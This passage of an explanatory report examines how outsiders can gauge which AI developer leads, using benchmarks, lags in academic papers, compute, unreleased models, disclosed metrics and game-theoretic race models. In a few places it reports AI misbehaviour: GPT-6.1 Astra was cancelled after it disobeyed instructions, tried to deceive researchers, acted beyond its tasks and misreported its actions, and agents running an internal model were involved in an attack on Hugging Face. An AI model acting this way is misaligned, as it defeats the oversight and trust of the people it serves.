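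In November 2026 METR extended the range of its tests with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Both numbers are third-hand, but a horizon that long would have been beyond the range of the old tests.

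METR also added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results help show what AI can't yet do, but tasks that every model fails, like tasks that every model passes, don't help rank developers.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their real work. He finds that models there handle much shorter tasks than benchmark results suggest, and that the gap has been growing. The ranking of developers would stay the same if benchmarks overstated every developer's models equally, but outsiders can't check whether they do, because Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Public tests also leave out unreleased models, and Zvi argues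 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent acceleration is clear only when these are counted.

### What academic papers test

Many doctors, teachers and officials learn about AI from academic studies of their own field rather than from benchmark tables. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how old the models in those studies are. The figures here come from the September 2026 revision of the paper, which was first posted in May.

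Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. They used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law, coding or education. They could calculate a gap for 12,668 of these by subtracting the ECI score of the highest-scoring model the paper tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

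The median gap between the best model a paper tested and the best available was 10.45 ECI points, or eight to nine months of progress at the recent pace. It ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, and about one paper in six had no gap. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year. Since the top ECI score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, the models researchers test are improving by only about 10 or 11 points a year.

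The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on an assumption about when researchers ran their tests. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. If they assumed 365 days, the median fell to 3.83 points, and if they assumed the day of publication, it rose to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, it was 3.52, which suggests that many researchers may have tested a fairly recent model and then waited about a year to publish. But papers that give a date are not typical, since 28% of papers in medicine did so, compared with 5% in coding. The literature lags and the gap widens under every assumption.

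The gap on the day of publication matters more to a reader than the gap on the day of the test, because the reader is just as far behind whether the researchers chose an old model or the journal was slow. The publication-day gap also doesn't depend much on the guess. It is close to the 14.84 points, or about a year of progress, that Gringras and Salahshoor got by treating the two days as the same. Someone who reads the paper two years later is about three years behind.

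Abstracts make the problem worse, because an estimated 52.5% of them draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 2.2% reported in the abstract whether it was on, and 21.2% reported it anywhere in the full text. A sentence such as "AI performs poorly at legal reasoning" may therefore be about a model from the year before, tested with its reasoning mode off.

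The conclusion may still be true for newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, and they found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. A sensible reader would check which model a paper tested and, unless someone has repeated the test, treat the result as a minimum for what current models can do. That assumes newer models have kept the older model's abilities, which is usually but not always true.

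Academic papers are an even poorer guide to which developer is ahead. GPT-4 was the most common model in the sample throughout 2024, although Claude 3 Opus had overtaken it on the ECI that February. In late 2025 and early 2026, GPT-4o was the most common, though it was by then more than a year old. A reader who judged developers by how often researchers test their models would have put OpenAI first throughout, whether or not it was leading. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that they found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked, and the papers they missed seem to test slightly older models.

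### Compute, data centers and revenue

Some of a developer's resources are visible even when it publishes nothing about them. A large data center needs land, building permits and a connection to the power grid, and anyone can buy satellite photographs of it. Analysts can use its power supply to estimate how many chips it holds and how large a training run it could support.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a site draws 150 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts. The site then has room for 100,000 chips. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that, the site could do about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. This is only an upper limit on training at the site in that period, because a developer also uses its chips to serve customers and run experiments. The developer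 may also rent more chips from a cloud company whose buildings don't carry the developer's name.

Analysts can instead estimate training compute from the model itself. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the model is closed, outsiders have to guess both the amount of text and the number of parameters, using hints such as price and speed for the latter. The compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training is harder still to estimate, because outsiders don't know how many practice attempts the model made.

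Even an accurate figure for training compute would not rank developers reliably. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but outside analysts, including Epoch AI's, think it took less compute to train. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that owed its ability mainly to pre-training. OpenAI probably built GPT-5 on a smaller model and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which at that point improved results more per unit of compute than further pre-training did. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute used for either model, so this is an inference. The saving was probably temporary, because reinforcement learning takes more compute as developers scale it up.

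The same was true across companies. Grok 3 used far more compute than DeepSeek's R1 and still scored slightly lower. Compute is better for ruling developers out than for ranking the leaders, since a company with very few chips is unlikely to train the best model, however good its methods are.

Outsiders have little evidence about the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Data centers are now the better evidence of compute, but they show what a developer could train next, not how good its current model is.

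Revenue shows how much customers are willing to spend, which depends on quality but also on price, marketing and existing contracts. It also responds slowly, because a business that has built its software around one model won't switch every seven weeks. Google was one of the richest companies in the field when it fell to roughly sixth place in August 2026, so money and rank can differ widely. For private companies, most revenue figures have come from leaks or from the companies themselves. Anthropic's recent stock market listing, which Newsroom America mentions, is starting to change that, because listed companies have to publish audited accounts.

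## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

Benchmark scores and time horizons mostly describe released models. A ranking based on them would still put developers in the right order if every company kept its newest model in-house for equally long, because each would have about the same amount of unreleased progress. If one company waits longer than another, the ranking can put the wrong company first.

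A developer that ranks second publicly can have the best internal model if it holds its models back slightly longer than the leader does. In September 2026 about 2 points separated the top two models on the ECI. Suppose their developers, A in first place and B in second, both improve at a steady 15 points a year. If B holds its models back x years longer than A, B's best internal model is 15x − 2 points ahead of A's. The two are level when B waits about seven weeks longer, and at two months B is half a point ahead, although it is still second in every public table. At the same rate, a difference of under three weeks would have been enough to cancel Claude Fable 5's lead when it took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points.

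The calculation shows only that the public order can be the reverse of the true one. Real developers improve in jumps, and half a point is far too small for the ECI to detect. Larger gaps are much less likely to be misleading. Released Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, so a Chinese developer would have to hold back its models seven months longer than its American rivals to be level with them.

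### Cases with known dates

Developers rarely announce when they finished a model, so most dates in the second column show only that the model existed by then.

| Model | Existed | How outsiders learned of it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | About September 2022 | OpenAI's launch, March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | Anthropic and AISI's tests, April 2026 | Restricted access only |
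| Anthropic, a Claude used on a problem about prime numbers | By August 2026 | Anthropic's account of the result, August 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | The press and OpenAI, late September 2026 | Shelved |
| OpenAI, the model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts | By October 2026 | The manuscripts, October 2026 | Still unreleased in late November 2026 |
| Anthropic, a "research" version of Claude | By 15 November 2026 | A proof, then the press, November 2026 | Still unreleased in late November 2026 |

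The date for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch (cited in Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Because the model kept changing during that time, the September 2022 version was probably worse than the one OpenAI released in March 2023, and the six-month delay probably hid less than six months of progress.

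Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but selected organisations could use it and AISI could test it, so it was less hidden than GPT-4 had been before its release. About two months after those tests, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class.

GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to release than the other unreleased models in the table. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar adds that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. The Journal reported that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils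 New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Judging by its version number, the newer model is at least as capable as the shelved one, though outsiders can't check this. If it is, the public waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for that level of capability. At 15 ECI points a year, that delay amounts to 0.7 to 1.9 points. The cancellation probably left a smaller gap between unreleased and released models than the ordinary preparation of GPT-4 did.

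The table includes only the cases that outsiders found out about. It would miss a model that a company built, used for a few months and replaced with a better one without ever mentioning it. Accidents have also exposed unreleased models, including those responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What employees told Axios

The strongest claim that the gap is now large comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills that both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released. They said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and that the models had become difficult or perhaps impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies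 could release the models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

In the replies that Axios printed, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic addressed the size of the gap between its unreleased and released models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

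This is testimony, and the report includes no measurements. Without a test score or a date, "far more powerful" could mean 5 ECI points or 25. People familiar with a debate about a model may not have used it, and those most alarmed by a new model are probably the most willing to call a reporter. Employees who own shares also benefit when the public believes their company has an extraordinary unreleased model. On the other hand, two dozen sources are a lot, and several accused their executives of being out of touch with the risks, which people trying to promote a company would be unlikely to do.

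Later coverage adds no independent support for the claim about powerful internal models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* and a shorter article by Yeni Şafak both take it from Axios. The Axios report is good evidence that many insiders believe a large gap exists. It doesn't show which of the two companies has the larger gap, and ranking them depends on that difference.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

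Mills's sources could cite a public example. Four days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given value. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important unsolved problem in their field.

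Anthropic had reported a smaller result in August. An unreleased Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann Hypothesis without proving the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic wrote that two of its own mathematicians, including Alpöge, had examined the work, and that Claude and another employee had translated it into a form a computer could check. At the time, the company did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The full proof followed three months later, after about six weeks of work, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Anthropic may have had a better model by then, or Alpöge may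 have guided a similar model better.

He posted the proof as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, rather than as an ordinary paper. A small program called the kernel checks that each step in the code follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that such a checker is an old-fashioned, strictly literal program, unlike the statistical model that helped find the proof, so it does not tend to accept plausible mistakes as a language model does.

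On 21 November the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's library of verified mathematics, certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It describes four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so the proof addressed the right problem. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

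Mathematicians outside the company have therefore checked the proof by machine. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). No person could check every step by hand, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the argument. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the communities certified only the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge says that his argument also proves a more general one. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided what to do about the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. None of this gives much reason to doubt that the theorem is true, since a mistake would now have to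 get past all of the checkers.

The proof shows less about the gap between internal and released models. Measuring that gap would require giving the best released Claude the same problem, the same mathematician and the same amount of computing, and nobody has reported doing so. Effort alone can make a large difference. In September an OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the company reportedly used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars on it. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University professor who was working on the same problem with Alpöge, said OpenAI had followed the route they were already taking with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the dispute over credit. If Buckmaster is right, part of the idea had already come from people and products other than OpenAI's unreleased model.

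Outsiders' predictions are more informative. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another of the Clay Institute's prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. People who followed the field closely, but could see only what companies released and published, had badly underestimated the coming progress. They had probably also underestimated the released models to some extent, as forecasters had often done before.

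Understanding AI also warns that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. A model could be years ahead of its rivals in number theory but level with them on office work, and an overall index would then put it only slightly ahead.

### Publishing the output but not the method

A mathematical proof is perhaps the clearest example of a result that a company can publish without the method behind it. Anyone can download Alpöge's code and confirm that the theorem is true, but the code does not show the model's size, how Anthropic trained it or how much computing the search took. The announcement didn't identify the version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia, and readers learned from later reports that it was unreleased.

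OpenAI did the same on a larger scale in October, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them, and mathematicians call the event "The Drop". The manuscripts gave outsiders more evidence of what the model could do than they usually have about a product on sale, but outsiders could not ask it their own questions.

Anyone judging who leads can treat such output as a minimum measure of a model's capability. A model that has proved a theorem can prove others of that difficulty, given enough effort and help, but the proof doesn't show how often the model fails. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year before the breakthroughs came, and the October manuscripts show the successes but not how many problems the model attempted. A company with a weaker model and a larger budget could publish an equally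 impressive collection by making many more attempts.

Companies and their staff also choose when to reveal the output. Alpöge found his proof late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and ETV Bharat report that he published it on 20 November, the day after the listing. A five-day delay makes no difference to a ranking, but a company that wanted to hide a lead for six months could withhold a proof as easily as it could withhold a model.

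Rivals learn something from a developer's results even when they don't know the method. OpenAI reportedly took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that other researchers were close to solving it. Knowing that a problem is feasible helps a competitor decide where to use its computing power, as the release of o1 did for reasoning models.

### Measures that developers publish about themselves

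Some developers have begun to publish figures on their internal progress. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index and estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index also measures how a company uses AI, so it could rise because staff had learned to delegate more, even if the model had not changed. No rival publishes a comparable figure, and a rival that delegated less might still have the better model.

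OpenAI's figures are closer to a direct measure of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 to support his argument for shared limits on development. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual in this field, the models gave the right token a typical probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the groundbreaking results in mathematics began after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability reaches about half, but doesn't know what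 they will be.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new pace, a two-month delay in releasing a model hides a drop of about 0.026, compared with less than 0.004 at the old pace. If the new pace continues, OpenAI would need about five months to lower log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70. But the second line covers only nine months, so it is based on few models, and the ECI has shown no acceleration of that size.

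METR's chart still shows the internal model, marked with a separate symbol. This is unusual and valuable because it puts an unreleased model on the same scale as its released predecessors. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that it had shared more than Anthropic.

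But the series covers only one company, and companies couldn't be ranked this way even if they all published such a series. OpenAI measures its models on a private collection of its own code, which rivals don't have. Developers also split text into tokens differently, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 250 on the same file. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. That difference is larger than OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem if the companies agreed on a file. Log-perplexity would still not measure what a model gains from later training, including reinforcement learning.

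### Whether companies will keep their best models

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether developers would release models able to speed up AI research. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company, government action or the version of the model. According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 made a looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced models for their own use.

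The participants' reasons are more useful than the count. The sample was small and not random. The researchers invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. One researcher developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the main charts. The participants were also predicting what companies would do a year before the events of late 2026, and most had no special knowledge of how long their competitors were holding models back.

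The fear of helping competitors came up in twelve interviews, and limited computing came up in ten. Chips that serve customers can't run a company's own experiments at the same time. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would have to charge customers ten times what the computing cost to earn as much from renting out the model as it would gain from using it for research. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows why the gap between unreleased and released models could grow. A model that can barely help with research is worth more as a product, but that could change as models get better at research.

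Ten interviews, however, mentioned financial pressure to release models. A startup founder pointed out that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing sales to do it. Bloomberg's account of the autumn fits this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after scrapping its predecessor, while seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI's employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released alongside Astra, as their default. This is weak evidence that the company's everyday work does not depend on a far stronger secret model.

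A company that needs revenue has to sell something, but not necessarily its best model. One PhD student in the study expected developers to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, so that rivals couldn't distil the original. Some of Mills's sources favour a similar arrangement for safety reasons, with outside access only through particular products for business, science and mathematics. Public tests would then measure the capability each company had chosen to sell, which could be lower than that of its best model.

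Leaks and boasting tell outsiders about a model without giving them access to it. The Wall Street Journal learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation within weeks of the planned launch, and most companies would announce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A developer would therefore struggle to keep a very large lead completely secret for a year. A two-month lead is easier to hide, and it can be enough to change which developer is ahead. Leaks between companies do more to keep leads small, since an engineer who changes jobs can help the new employer catch up before either company has released anything.

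Safety measures can widen or narrow the gap between unreleased and released models. Stricter tests before release, such as those OpenAI described to Axios, widen it if training continues at the same speed. Delaying training narrows it, because released models have time to catch up. Anthropic says it has delayed training for one recent model, and OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn, then resumed after cutting off their internet access.

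## Whether hidden capability makes a race more dangerous

When a company keeps its best model to itself, its rivals usually know little more about that model than the public does. They have to guess how good it is, and their guess can affect how long they spend making their own next model safe.

Some people think secrecy makes the race more dangerous, because a company that can't see its rivals' models will assume the worst and skimp on safety to keep up. Others think visibility does more harm, because a company that sees a rival right behind it knows it could lose its lead by spending another month on testing. Researchers have used game theory to work out when each effect is stronger.

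### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

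A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, everyone knows that A has a capability of 1.5 and B has 1.2, and e is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0. B could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of success instead of the nothing it gets by losing. A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2. B can't beat that even with no precautions, so A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

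In general, suppose the gap in capability is Δ and A's safety level is s. B can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ, and winning would be worth that same amount to B. Letting A win is worth s(1 − e) to B. B therefore holds back if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e. A picks the highest safety level that meets this condition. If e were 0.5 in the example, A could choose 0.6 and the risk would fall to 40%.

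Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability, with µ at 2 and e at 1. Let A have capability x and safety s. If B sets its safety at half its capability, A wins whenever B's capability is below 2(x − s), which happens with probability x − s. A's expected payoff is then s(x − s), which is greatest when s is x/2. Each team therefore sets its safety at half its own capability, regardless of the other team's capability.

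In the last case, teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If both teams are at full safety and one cuts its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the added risk to those wins reduces its expected benefit by ε/2. It gains nothing by cutting, so both teams stay at full safety.

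The table applies these rules to four pairs of teams and gives the chance of disaster.

| Capabilities | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that learns its own capability may find that it is weak, and it then takes risks to compensate. When teams also learn each other's capabilities, closely matched teams take more risk and unevenly matched teams take less. With these values, the increase is larger than the decrease, so average risk rises.

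Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about capabilities, but their formulas give exceptions. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, the average risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities. If µ rises to 2, which means capability matters more relative to cutting corners, the risk is 19% with hidden capabilities and 23% with known ones. A race with hidden capabilities is then dangerous only if all the teams happen to be weak, which is rare, whereas a race with known capabilities is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close.

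The number of competitors can matter more than what they know about each other. With µ at 2 and e at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% when teams know nothing, and to about 67% in both other cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge.

### When luck decides part of the race

In this model, the most capable team always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption because research involves luck. It keeps enmity and the choice between safety and performance, but limits the race to two states building a dangerous military technology, such as an engineered pathogen or a powerful AI system. If one state's score is k higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−mk)).

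The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the winner is random. A developer with a lead of 0.3 has a 57% chance of winning if m is 1, 86% if m is 6 and 99.8% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is "less risky than the private information scenario except under high decisiveness". In their main numerical example, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information becomes riskier at m = 6. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that states are at least as safe when none knows any state's capability as when each knows only its own.

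The case of two equal states shows why decisiveness matters. If e is 1 and both know that they are equal, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, or full safety if m is 2 or less. The chance of disaster is 80% when m is 10, 50% when m is 4 and zero when m is 2. When m is low, reducing safety hardly changes who wins, so it isn't worth the danger. Hidden capabilities cause a different problem, because a weak state that can't see its rival's capability may take risks in the hope that the rival is weak too. When luck plays a part, the weak state sometimes wins.

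The advantage of secrecy in a decisive race may also be small. The 2013 formulas apply when m is extremely large. With the values from the example, they give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are public or private.

It is hard to tell how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when a new technology iterates on an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into results. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's error from much smaller models, which fits that description. But no developer has yet won a lasting advantage, since the top place on the ECI changes hands about every seven weeks.

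Competitors' behaviour depends on how decisive they believe the race is. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about language models could add to the danger, though they relied on a survey that put human-level AI decades away. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies the race is about as decisive as possible.

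Both models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend theirs to cover the case where the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each state then gives up more for its precautions than it gains in safety, so both take fewer. In the simplest version, where states know nothing and e is 1, splitting the danger equally halves the level of safety. This extension seems closer to AI than the basic model. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident ran an internal OpenAI research model, so the danger came from a model that had not yet given OpenAI a place in any public ranking.

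Learning that the gap is large might not calm a hostile laggard. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related 2021 work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. The case for openness therefore depends on both how hostile the competitors are and how close they are in capability.

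### Publishing methods

The race models concern what competitors know about each other's capabilities, but publishing a method also changes those capabilities, because rivals can use it. Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the 2013 model, considered this effect in a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought openness would mostly be good for society in the short term. In the long term, he worried that sharing science and source code could leave several developers close together just as the most powerful systems arrive. The leader could then be unable to spend time on precautions without losing the race.

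The 2013 formula shows how large this effect could be. If e is 1 and both teams know that the gap between them is 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 without falling behind, and the risk is 20%. If the leader then publishes a method that halves the gap to 0.4, the risk triples to 60%, even if the laggard is no more reckless than before.

Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety techniques. A shared technique helps every team that adopts it, including a rival that might otherwise win with a less safe system. But some safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also improve capability, so a developer that publishes one may narrow its own lead.

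His argument applies less to developers that are close in capability, because knowledge spreads between them anyway and withholding a paper may preserve a lead of only a few weeks. Those weeks could still be valuable if the leader spends them on safety, but it can keep a method secret without doing so.

### Missiles, satellites and code reds

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as their example of an imagined lead. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned they had been wrong, the United States had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviets hoped the Americans would see themselves as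 far behind and give up. Instead, the Americans built faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information might have prevented the race.

The example supports the claim that rivals assume the worst, but the false estimate can't fully explain why the American missile programme became so large. The estimate may have helped to start the programme, but the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it knew that the Soviet lead was imaginary. Similarly, fear of a German bomb drove the American atomic bomb project at first, but Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

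Their example of a race that visibility made worse is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States had underestimated the Soviet programme and was not hurrying its own. After the launch, President Eisenhower gave the American project priority. One attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. But Sputnik and Khrushchev's boast came in the same month and concerned the same two rivals, so it is hard to tell whether the Americans were responding to the launch or the boast.

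AI companies have had similar alarms. Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and OpenAI declared one three years later after Google released Gemini 3. Both companies reacted to products that anyone could use, which fits the claim that a visible rival speeds up a race. However, a code red shows only that a company moved people to urgent work, not that it cut its safety testing, which is what the race models are about.

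The two cases also can't show that visible rivals cause more alarm than hidden ones. Outsiders easily notice an emergency that follows a famous launch, but they may never hear of one that follows a rumour. At least one such case has been reported, in which OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that other researchers were close to solving it.

Other events of 2026 fit neither claim well. OpenAI and Anthropic were very close on the ECI in the autumn, and each could see the other's released models. A decisive race between such close rivals should have made both cut their precautions. Yet OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. One explanation is that some of the harm from an accident falls on the company that caused it, through lost customers and new laws, while in the models of the race a disaster harms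 everyone equally. Another is that OpenAI didn't believe a delay of a few weeks would decide the race.

### Amodei's call to slow down

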